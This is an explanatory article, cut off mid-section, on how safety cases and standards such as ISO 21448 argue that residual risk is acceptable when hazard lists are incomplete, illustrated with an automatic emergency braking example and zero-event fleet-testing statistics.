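# How safety standards argue that risk is acceptable when the list of failures is incomplete

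## What a safety case can claim when the list of hazards is incomplete

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, usually to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor. The practice formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). It spread after industrial disasters, including the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*).

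Almost every safety case starts from a list of things that could go wrong, and the people who write the list know it may have gaps. For example, a car will meet roads that its designers never drove. The committees that write standards for driver assistance, autonomous products and aircraft therefore accept an argument instead of a complete list. The argument has much the same structure in each field.

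### The terms, on one example

Automatic emergency braking uses radar and a camera to scan the road ahead, and its software applies the brakes when it predicts a collision that the driver is not avoiding. On a clear motorway, the software could mistake a steel sign gantry for a stopped lorry and brake hard, and the car behind could run into the back.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The hazard here is unnecessary hard braking in traffic. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this case, the probability depends on how often another car follows closely, how often the false braking occurs, and how likely the following driver is to avoid a collision.

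A failure catalogue lists the ways a system or component can fail, such as the radar reporting an object that does not exist, the camera freezing, or a brake valve sticking. Engineers use it in the hazard analysis, but it is not enough on its own. In the gantry example, every component may have worked to its specification, yet the car braked unnecessarily.

The hazard log is the maintained record of each known hazard, with its risk, controls, status and owner. The entry for false braking might list two controls: radar and camera must agree before the car brakes hard, and the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place, and it can include risk from hazards that are not in the log. The BCMpedia glossary entry *Residual Risk* quotes an ISO definition with the note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk".

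The word "safe" has a similar ambiguity. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which covers every hazard the car has, known or not. But in the next clause of the same guide, they explain "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". A gantry that nobody thought of therefore counts against the car only under the first wording.

### The shape of the argument

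Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, draw the usual argument as a tree. For the braking system it would run:

- Top claim: the braking system is acceptably safe on public roads.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard in the hazard log.
- Supporting claims: the controls keep the risk of braking without need acceptably low; they do the same for the risk of not braking before a collision; and so on down the log.
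- Side claim: the log holds the hazards that matter.

Test results and analyses provide evidence for the supporting claims. In Hawkins and colleagues' diagram, the side claim, "All hazards are completely and correctly identified", is an unsupported assumption attached to the strategy.

A little notation makes the dependence plain. Write $H$ for the set of hazards the car really has, $L$ for the hazards in the log, and $r(h)$ for the expected harm from hazard $h$ with the present controls in place. If expected harms simply add up (they may not, since hazards can interact), then

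$$R = \sum_{h \in L} r(h) + \sum_{h \in H \setminus L} r(h)$$

Work on the listed hazards addresses only the first sum, but the top claim is about $R$, which includes both sums. There is no reason to presume that the second sum is small, because nobody designed controls for the hazards in it.

The standard cautionary example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the accident found that the Nimrod safety case "missed the key dangers", as Hawkins reports, and that preparing it with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. By his account, the dangers could have been found, so the accident is strong evidence that a careless search for hazards can be disastrous, but rather weak evidence about how many hazards a careful search would miss.

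### Why the side claim resists proof

Analysts go through a description of the system and its surroundings part by part and ask what happens if each part does not behave as intended. They do not ask about anything the description omits. If the description of a motorway leaves out sign gantries, examining the other entries more carefully will not add them. A second analysis of the same description will tend to produce the same list, which shows that the analysts were consistent but does not show that the list is complete.

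Logic can guarantee completeness only when the categories cover every possibility. Hawkins and colleagues use such a division for an insulin pump, where the patient either commanded an infusion or did not, and they remark that one might call this pair a tautology. A similar division works for the braking system. At any moment braking is either needed or not, and the car either brakes or does not, so "braked without need" and "failed to brake when needed" cover every wrong choice between braking and not braking.

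A hazard log can name a hazard and still leave the situations that cause it unclear or unlisted. Some insulin pumps take commands over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definition of a commanded infusion may leave it unclear whether a dose sent by an attacker counts as commanded. Similarly, a log may list "braked without need" as a hazard but omit the gantry, a steel drain cover and a low sun as causes. ISO 21448 addresses the problem of missing situations by sorting scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

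In the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe a systematic search for hazardous scenarios. For each decision the machine makes, analysts combine the possible true states of the world with the states the machine may have registered, then work out the result of every available action. In one example, similar to the gantry case, a driverless car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there, and a rear-end collision may follow. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that an urban street has too many possible scenarios for anyone to list them all. Yet the top claim in their template for this part of the argument is that all hazardous scenarios "are identified". Only the explanation beneath it uses the defensible wording, "sufficiently identified".

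The sufficiency claim is the weaker claim that engineers have searched for hazards well enough, rather than found them all. The evidence for it includes which methods they used, who took part in the search, and what independent reviewers or simulations found that the first pass had missed. In the notation above, good evidence gives a reason to think that $H \setminus L$ contains little of importance.

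A safety case usually combines the search for hazards with a bound on residual risk and a duty to update. The bound limits the total risk from unlisted hazards without identifying them, for instance by citing a long distance driven without a crash from any cause. The duty to update requires the developer to record hazards that appear in service, add them to the list and act on them. UL 4600 relies heavily on this feedback. None of the three is enough alone. A search goes out of date as traffic and software change, and a bound from test driving holds only for roads like the test roads. Updating begins only after somebody has encountered the hazard, which may be acceptable when the result is a dented bumper but not when it is an airliner crash.

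### Chance and missing knowledge

ISO's risk management vocabulary (2022) defines uncertainty as a deficiency of information, even a partial one. This definition covers rather different situations. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a paper from Bosch on automated driving, Gansch and Adee (2023) distinguish them using a toy universe of two planets.

Gansch and Adee distinguish aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty. An observer who keeps recording the positions of two planets can state the probability of finding one of them in a given region. The uncertainty about where the planet is at a given instant is aleatory, because the model treats the position as a matter of chance and more observation will not change this. The uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is epistemic, because the observer knows they are estimates from a limited number of sightings, and each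 new sighting improves them. The uncertainty is ontological if a third planet makes the two move in ways the model rules out. The observer had no estimate of the third planet because the model had no place for it.

Radar noise occasionally produces a false echo at random. Engineers can estimate how often this happens roughly after ten thousand kilometres of driving, and precisely after a million. But a better estimate of the noise rate will not reveal a hazard they left out of their model, such as a gantry that makes the car brake. That braking may not be random at all, since the car might brake every time it passes under the gantry.

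Earlier classifications divided uncertainty into only two kinds, chance and lack of knowledge, and Gansch and Adee admit that their own line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. The two-part division is enough to classify a missing hazard as lack of knowledge. Gansch and Adee expect safeguards inside the vehicle, such as redundant sensors, to work poorly against ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They put more hope in observation after release. They also hold that ontological uncertainty never goes away entirely in an open setting, so the safety case should show how the developer has dealt with it.

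### Confidence arguments and defeaters

The sufficiency claim needs a place in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues complain that authors mix evidence about the system with evidence about the quality of that evidence, which makes their arguments long and rambling and the weak points hard to see. They propose two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing each step of the safety argument. It attaches to marked points in the safety argument, which are the inferences, the items of evidence, and background material such as the hazard list.

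They call any gap in knowledge that rules out total confidence an assurance deficit. The confidence argument must give grounds for the step in question, show that deficits were looked for, and show that the remaining ones are tolerable. Their template allows two arguments that a deficit is tolerable, either that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that the rest of the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit.

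It is hard to argue that a safety claim would hold even if the hazard list were incomplete because, as Hawkins and colleagues note, an omitted hazard might invalidate the claim. The argument is easier if the design includes protections that work whatever the cause, such as a cap on how long a car may brake hard without a second sensor confirming the obstacle. Without such protections, the safety case must include an argument that an important omission is unlikely. Hawkins and colleagues leave such likelihoods to expert judgement, but here the experts would be judging the likelihood of a hazard they have not thought of. In the worked example by Hawkins and colleagues, they name confidence in the hazard list as one of the points that need an argument, but they develop only a different point in detail, the accuracy of a pump's design document.

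Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They would judge it by what supports the case, what counts against it, and what doubts remain.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. Hawkins, who mostly calls defeaters "challenges", wants developers to write them into the argument as they build it, partly to counter confirmation bias. He distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. Suppose a developer claims that the hazard log is complete. A driver's report of false braking under a gantry rebuts the claim if the log has no such entry. Learning that only brake engineers attended the hazard workshop undercuts the claim, because the workshop is then a poor reason to believe the log is complete, even though it might be. Developers can answer a defeater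 with a further argument, and Hawkins would keep both on record for reviewers.

Much depends on how well the objections are answered. One of his diagrams raises the objection that structured brainstorming is a bad way to find threats, and replies that standards recommend it. The diagram is only meant to illustrate a notation, so it would be unfair to read much into it, but the reply is a bad model because it shows only that the method is customary, not how many threats it misses.

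In Hawkins's 2025 insulin pump example, the hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. He then raises the possibility that the log is incomplete, citing evidence that materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. He first responds by adding allergic reaction to the log. He also calls for a confidence argument about the process that produced the log, and for monitoring to find new hazards while the pump is in use. The earlier paper by Hawkins and colleagues used much the same example, but its list already included both allergic reaction and electric shock. The 2025 log omits electric shock even after the correction. The omission is presumably unimportant because these are simplified teaching examples, but someone who read only the later argument would have no way to notice it.

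Adding the allergy to the log resolves the rebuttal, but the undercutting doubt remains because we now know that the search that produced the log missed something.

### What counts as acceptable risk

Even a trustworthy figure for total risk would not settle whether that risk is low enough. ISO/IEC base tolerable risk on "the current values of society", and engineers have turned that into several working principles.

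The British test for acceptable risk is that it be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Australian rail law has a similar test. Acmena's *Is Too Much Safety Safe* (2023) describes a duty to eliminate safety risk or, where that is impossible, to reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable.

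French railway engineers ask that a new system be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in service. Because the comparison is between total risks, a new braking system could be acceptable even if it caused some rear-end collisions that the old one did not, provided it reduced other risks by at least as much.

The minimum endogenous mortality criterion comes from German railway practice. Its baseline is the death rate of older children, the lowest of any age group in a developed country, at roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add only a small fraction of this to anyone's risk of death, customarily at most 1 in 100,000 a year. This limit allows for each person being exposed to about twenty such systems.

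In 2017, a German government ethics commission set a positive risk balance as the test for automated driving, meaning that the technology must cause less harm overall than human drivers do. Hawkins and colleagues caution in their York guidance that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from its conventional equivalent, so a direct comparison may not show what is safe enough.

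These principles set how much risk is tolerable, but they include no method for measuring the risk from hazards nobody listed. This is the biggest problem for ALARP, because an engineer cannot weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk from a hazard she doesn't know about. Comparisons with existing systems or human drivers work better once enough cars are on the road, because a count of crashes includes those with unforeseen causes. Before release there is no such count, and a forecast based on the developer's hazard log omits the same hazards as the log.

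## ISO 21448 and scenarios that are hazardous but unknown

ISO's older safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed radar chip or software that departs from its specification, and rests on the assumption that the car's intended function is safe. A braking system that stops the car for a gantry may have no fault, so ISO 26262 doesn't cover it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers such hazards. Engineers call the subject SOTIF.

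### Dangerous behaviour without a fault

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what the developer specified or in what the technology can do. A specification is insufficient if, for instance, it omits an uncommon road sign and the car therefore cannot handle it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range.

Neither kind of weakness causes harm until it is activated by a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the driving scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the low accuracy of the perception software is the performance insufficiency.

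In its notes to the definitions, ISO adds that both kinds of insufficiency can be "either known or unknown" at a given point in the system's life. The definitions therefore cover weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

A triggering condition does not always lead to harm. Hard braking, for example, is dangerous only when another car follows too closely. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) add in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that a momentary error is usually harmless and that danger comes from errors that persist or repeat. They find that the standard lacks concepts for such sequences of errors, although learned perception software produces them.

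ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers. It classifies switching on a highway function in a town as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car can't correct its mistakes, although falling asleep is not itself a triggering condition.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead the car to behave hazardously. The area numbers below follow the list in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), and the examples are for the braking system.

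| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a stopped lorry on a dry road, for which the car brakes correctly | Area 2: the steel gantry, before anyone has fixed the problem |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd roadside sculpture that the car would pass without trouble | Area 3: no developer can give an example |

Developers shrink the hazardous areas in two steps. They first discover a scenario in Area 3 through analysis or testing, which moves it to Area 2. They then change the design so that the car behaves properly in that scenario, which moves it to Area 1. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car as well as the road, so a software update could presumably make a safe scenario hazardous again. They also note that whether a scenario is "known" depends on whose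 scenario database one consults.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. An Area 3 with one common scenario could be worse than one with a thousand very rare scenarios, although rare conditions may account for much of the total risk if there are enough of them.

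### Clauses 5 and 6: from a design to a limit on risk

Clauses 5 to 13 describe the standard's activities. The following paragraphs apply them to the braking system in order, relying mainly on the clause-by-clause summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

Under Clause 5, engineers turn the idea for a function into a specification and design. For emergency braking, these would set out the speeds at which the system works, how hard it may brake, what the radar and camera each contribute, and the known limits of both sensors. Engineers revise the specification and design when work under later clauses calls for changes.

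Under Clause 6, engineers use the specification to identify hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle and the hazards that could follow. The standard's example is unintended braking after a false detection, with hazards that include a rear-end collision and occupants falling. The engineers may drop a behaviour if every hazard it could cause is either generally controllable or harmless. Rear-end collisions are neither, so the engineers must keep unintended braking in the analysis.

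Clause 6.5 then requires acceptance criteria for the residual risk. They represent the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO defines "unreasonable" by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". A criterion can be qualitative. For example, the developer of a lane-keeping system might argue that an unwanted steering movement is acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. For quantitative criteria, the standard lists the principles of acceptable risk that European engineers already use, including ALARP, minimum endogenous mortality and positive risk balance, but it allows others.

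In the braking example, unintended braking by the system must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The benchmark comes from traffic statistics:

$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

where $M$ is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, $A$ is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, and $B$ is the average distance between collisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's vehicles cover 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. Then $B$ is 2 million kilometres. If the statistics are uncertain, the standard suggests using the highest plausible $M$ and the lowest plausible $A$, which lengthens $B$ and makes the criterion stricter. A safety factor of 2 would raise the required average distance between unintended brakings to 4 million kilometres.

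Betschinske and colleagues note that this benchmark is strict because many unintended brakings end without a collision. They interpret the example as a positive risk balance, in which the system must not cause more collisions than it prevents. On that interpretation, they add, the benchmark is also lenient, because it uses the number of all rear-end collisions and no braking system prevents them all.

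The criterion limits unintended braking from any cause, listed or not, so it can partly compensate for an incomplete list of triggering conditions. It cannot compensate for a missing hazardous behaviour. In the model that Betschinske and colleagues derive from the standard, each hazardous behaviour needs its own criterion and tests, so a behaviour that engineers overlook in Clause 6 gets neither. For emergency braking, engineers can avoid this omission by dividing hazardous behaviour into braking without need and failing to brake when needed. A car that also steers, overtakes and negotiates junctions can behave hazardously in many more ways, and no such simple division covers them all.

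### Clauses 7 to 10: searching, fixing and testing what is known

Clause 7 requires a systematic search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, starting from the design, the hazardous behaviours and the acceptance criteria. For unintended braking, the engineers might list steel gantries, drain covers and a low sun as triggering conditions. They then estimate whether the car's response to each is acceptable. The output is the list and a decision on whether the car can meet the criteria without a design change.

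The standard requires developers to search for triggering conditions and evaluate those they find. It does not require them to claim that the list is complete, though this is the first stage where they might have done so. Clause 11 deals with the unlisted conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima complain that the standard recommends analysing the system's architecture without giving a concrete method. That may be a little harsh, because the contents list of the 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), includes an annex with adapted safety analyses and an application of STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control actions. Their objection is perhaps more about detail, since they want a method that derives dangerous error patterns for each software module.

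Suppose the engineers decide that the car brakes under gantries too often. Under Clause 8, they can modify the system, restrict where or how it operates, hand authority back to the driver, or take measures against misuse. In this case, they require the camera to confirm the object detected by the radar before the car brakes hard. The process then starts again at Clause 5 with the new design.

Once no further change seems necessary, the developer follows Clause 9 to turn the acceptance criteria into a verification and validation strategy. The developer must justify the strategy's test methods and validation targets. A validation target is a value used to argue that the car meets an acceptance criterion. For example, a target may require an endurance run of a stated length without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework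 for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes splitting an overall criterion into targets for different classes of scenario, each with a required level of coverage and statistical confidence.

ISO 21448 mentions performance targets for parts of a system, such as an object detector, but doesn't define the term. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) surveys earlier work on such targets and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. A detector might meet its target in dry daylight but miss it in rain at night, and an average over both conditions could hide the failure.

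Clause 10 applies the strategy to known scenarios. Engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately, then the integrated system. They drive the modified car under many gantries, on a track or in simulation, and use the results to evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios.

### Clause 11: the unknown scenarios

Under Clause 11, engineers evaluate the same car against the same acceptance criteria, but they cannot write test cases for scenarios they do not know about. The recommended methods include searching real roads for new scenarios and long-term fleet testing. The outputs are validation results and an evaluation of the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the developer evaluates the risk of known scenarios explicitly, while the case for the unknown ones depends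 on statistical testing.

ISO 21448 requires the likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour to be "sufficiently small", as Birkemeyer and colleagues quote it. This is weaker than a claim of completeness, which would be that Area 3 is empty. Area 3 may contain any number of scenarios, provided that cars seldom encounter them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from an industry body for vehicle testing standards, gives the same reading in two parts: the function must behave safely in known scenarios, and encountering further unsafe ones must be sufficiently unlikely.

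A test fleet can estimate how often the car brakes unintentionally, even if engineers don't know which scenarios cause it. They count unintended brakings over a distance calculated from the acceptance criterion and the confidence they want. If the fleet drives that distance without any, the car meets its target, but Area 3 may still contain unknown scenarios that would cause one.

Such driving is expensive, so companies have good reason to look for substitutes. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of reducing it and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. A subsidiary of the car-parts maker Continental funded and took part in the study. A supplier would presumably have welcomed a shortcut, so the negative result is somewhat more believable.

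The clause is important but short. The contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) places it on pages 50 to 52 of about 180. A companion standard, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), offers more help with the search. Its annexes cover constrained random testing to identify unknown critical scenarios and whether traffic data are sufficient to set the ranges of test parameters.

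### Clause 12: the argument for release

The documents from all the earlier clauses enter Clause 12. The developer reviews them, argues that the function is safe enough, and produces a recommendation on whether to release it. The 2021 draft has an annex of about twenty pages with example arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a format for argument trees. For the braking system, the main claims might be:

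- With camera confirmation, known triggering conditions such as gantries cause unintended braking rarely enough to meet the acceptance criterion.
- During fleet testing on representative roads, the rate of unintended braking from all causes met the validation target.
- The search for triggering conditions used suitable methods, and the developer has dealt with everything it found.
- A process is ready to detect and resolve problems after release.

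These claims replace the assumption that the list is complete. The second covers the unlisted triggering conditions, the third supports the belief that few important ones are missing, and the fourth limits how long a missing one should stay off the list. Each claim can fail separately. The second is the most informative because a count from a fleet can show that it is false, whereas the third depends on judgement about what makes a search suitable.

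### Clause 13: a scenario becomes known

The inputs to Clause 13 are the released car, the residual risk estimated at release, and field data. The clause requires the developer to define a monitoring process, which includes checking that the estimate was accurate. The output is a set of resolved issues, some of which require design changes.

Suppose that customers' cars cover 50 million kilometres in the first months, and the developer records three unintended brakings. Engineers find that all three happened late in the afternoon, when the shadow of a bridge fell across a steel drain cover. The radar detected the metal, and the camera misclassified the shadow as the back of a car. Because the two detections matched, the system braked for a vehicle that was not there. The engineers had listed drain covers under Clause 7 but assumed that the camera would always reject them.

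The scenario has moved from Area 3 to Area 2. Nothing needs to change in Clause 6, because the hazardous behaviour is still unintended braking and the criterion is still 4 million kilometres. In Clause 7, the engineers add the shadow on the drain cover as a triggering condition. They also add a functional insufficiency they had missed: both sensors can be wrong for related reasons. Under Clause 8, they change the software so that the car brakes hard only if the object also has a plausible height. They test the new version on drain covers under Clause 10, and if it passes, the scenario moves to Area 1. They must also decide how much of the fleet testing to repeat, because the earlier kilometres were driven with different software. The revised results go into a new release argument under Clause 12.

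Three events in 50 million kilometres is one per about 17 million kilometres, well within the criterion. The release argument was therefore right about the rate of unintended braking, even though the list of triggering conditions was incomplete. Thirty events would have been one per about 1.7 million kilometres, showing that the residual-risk estimate was wrong as well. Either conclusion requires an accurate count, and few drivers are likely to report a moment of unexplained braking, so the car needs some way to record it.

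### What the standard leaves out

ISO excludes several sources of harm from the standard:

- faults covered by ISO 26262;
- cybersecurity threats, which belong to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434;
- harm directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam;
- electric shock, fire, smoke, radiation and similar hazards, unless the intended function directly causes them;
- deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse.

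The standard is also not meant for established functions, such as airbags and stability control, that already have well-trusted methods. The 2021 draft's example of feature abuse was a fake hand fixed to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for the driver's grip. The standard covers a driver who dozes off, but not if the driver attached the fake hand first.

As a result, Area 3 leaves out some of the unknown scenarios that could make the car dangerous. If an attacker feeds the radar a false echo, the car brakes just as it did under the gantry, but that scenario belongs in another analysis. Area 3 also leaves out property damage, because the standard inherits a definition of harm limited to people, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. A residual-risk figure under ISO 21448 therefore covers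 only part of the total risk that a safety case for the whole car has to address.

### From 2019 to the next edition

ISO first published the standard as a specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). It applied mainly to emergency braking and to driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human still supervises the driving. Developers could consider it for higher levels but were warned that they might need additional measures. The 2022 standard covers levels 1 to 5, from simple assistance to full automation.

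The 2019 contents list ends at Clause 12, on release, and has no clause on operation, so the loop that caught the drain cover was not yet a formal part of the process. ISO added one, Clause 13, in 2022. The committee also moved the limit on risk ahead of the test that shows the limit is met. Clause 6.5 specified a validation target in 2019, but in 2022 it specifies acceptance criteria for the residual risk, and the targets follow in Clause 9.

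In the 2019 version of ISO 21448, only the stated objectives were binding, so a developer could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that they had been achieved. The 2022 edition keeps the objectives and adds a list of work products, the documents that each activity should produce. This gives an assessor more to inspect, but the documents still have to be persuasive.

ISO 21448 is being revised, and the revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* entered its study stage on 3 July 2026, with the same scope and exclusions as the 2022 edition. Learned components may get more attention outside this standard, since ISO has already written a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

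### How much is enough?

Birkemeyer and colleagues object that ISO 21448 doesn't show how large the hazardous areas are. The standard lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but has no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. They argue that this leaves manufacturers without a clear point at which they may release a car.

A review of 159 research articles on generating test scenarios, selected from 892 search results, compared the techniques with two requirements derived from ISO 21448. The scenarios had to cover the car's intended operating conditions and foreseeable misuse, and they had to help reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. No existing technique met both requirements. Techniques that search for dangerous situations tend to keep searching near those they have already found, while techniques that combine road elements systematically do not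 specifically look for dangerous situations. Every automated technique omitted some things that a real road might contain. The omissions included gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a broken bulb in a traffic light.

That result is good evidence against the claim that generated scenarios cover the real world, but weaker evidence against Clause 11. Birkemeyer and colleagues hold that a proper safety argument needs knowledge about completeness, but engineers can estimate a rate of hazardous behaviour from a representative sample of a fleet's driving, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without asking every voter. Birkemeyer and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend scenarios that represent the operating conditions instead of covering them. Their complaint about measurement still holds. They found no measurable definition of a hazardous or a known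 scenario, so they had to rely on their own judgement of both to sort the techniques into the four areas.

Putze and colleagues find an earlier problem, in deciding what to count. The standard never defines "hazardous behaviour". Its diagrams explain the term through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but the definitions of both rely on that same term. An acceptance criterion formally concerns harm, but the standard also uses acceptance criteria for hazardous behaviour. The braking example mixes the two by comparing a rate of unintended braking with a rate of human collisions. Two developers with identical cars could reach very different safety figures, depending on whether they counted harm or hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues propose defining a hazard as any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The current revision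 of the standard would be an obvious opportunity to adopt these definitions.

ISO describes ISO 21448 as "a general argument framework and guidance". It was not meant to be a test protocol, so the developer has to choose suitable methods and justify the choice. A validation target depends on the market and on how people will use the car, so a single required test distance would make little sense for both a motorway braking assistant and a driverless taxi.

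This answers the demand for a universal number, but it does not help an assessor decide whether a particular developer has done enough, and that decision can have legal consequences. Putze and colleagues report that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that under German rules, complying with the standard is enough to show that a safety assessment reflects the state of the art. The standard leaves the assessor to judge whether the developer's argument is sufficient, so meeting that part of the law can depend on the assessor's judgment.

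## How much testing a residual-risk claim needs

A test fleet's records include unintended brakings from both listed and unlisted causes, so they can support a claim that the total rate is below a limit. The distance the fleet must drive depends on how low that limit is and how much risk of a wrong conclusion the developer accepts.

### The zero-event rule

The simplest test is to drive a fixed distance and pass the car only if nothing happens. For events that occur independently at a steady rate $\lambda$, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly $k$ events in a distance $\tau$:

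$$P(X=k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\tau}(\lambda\tau)^k}{k!}$$

For $k=0$ this is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. Now let $A$ be the highest acceptable rate. A car exactly at the limit gets through the test with probability $e^{-A\tau}$, and a more dangerous car has a smaller chance. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the accepted chance of passing a car that is too dangerous, and sets $e^{-A\tau} = \alpha$. Solving for the distance gives

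$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, usually described as 95% confidence, $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so the fleet must drive about three times the acceptable average distance between events. If the criterion is one unintended braking per 4 million kilometres, the fleet must drive about 12 million kilometres without one.

Betschinske and colleagues take the same formula from an annex of ISO 21448. The standard sets no minimum confidence level, and its example uses a low one. Betschinske and colleagues give it as 67% and say that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. Those figures don't quite match, since the formula gives 4.2 times for 67% and 4.6 times for 63%. At either confidence level, about one in three cars just over the limit would pass.

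The probability that a car is dangerous after it has passed depends on which cars enter the test, so it should not be confused with $\alpha$. If a company tested twenty designs that were all slightly over the limit, with $\alpha = 0.05$, it would expect one to pass, and that design would certainly be too dangerous.

The rule also rejects many cars that are safer than required. A car with half the acceptable rate has only a 22% chance of passing at $\alpha = 0.05$, and even a car with a tenth of the acceptable rate fails about one time in four. Developers can reduce the chance of such failures by fixing a permitted number of events in advance and driving further. Permitting one event raises the multiple from 3.0 to 4.7, and permitting two raises it to 6.3. Developers cannot start with the zero-event test and switch to the one-event test after an event, because that would give a car with exactly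 the acceptable rate a second chance to pass and raise its overall chance from 5% to nearly 8%.

### Deaths and false braking

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to fully autonomous cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock start from the binomial distribution, treating each mile as a separate trial, but at such low rates this barely changes the result.

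Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. For reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, the required distance falls to 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could cover in two months. For reported crashes, it falls to 1.6 million miles.

The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also consider fleets that do have fatal crashes. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, a developer who wants an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence needs 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. If the rate is only 5% lower, the distance is 215 billion miles. The human benchmark would also change during the test, as it did between 1994 and 2013, when the American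 death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they release the cars. Their arithmetic is correct, but the time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. A fleet that size would be closer to a public launch than a test, and the people on those roads would bear the risk while developers gathered the evidence.

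A braking assistant is easier to test. In an invented example, the acceptance criterion is one injury from unintended braking per 10 million kilometres. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the fleet must drive about 30 million kilometres without such an injury. If only 1 in 100 unintended brakings injures anyone, the criterion is equivalent to one unintended braking per 100,000 kilometres. Testers can then count unintended brakings instead of injuries, and about 300,000 kilometres without one is enough.

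The hundredfold saving depends entirely on the figure of 1 in 100. If the true figure were 1 in 20, the fleet would have to drive 1.5 million kilometres, and a developer who stopped at 300,000 would have ruled out only injury rates more than five times the limit.

### When the number means anything

Driving 300,000 kilometres around an empty test track would satisfy the formula but show almost nothing about the risk on public roads. The calculation is informative only under four conditions.

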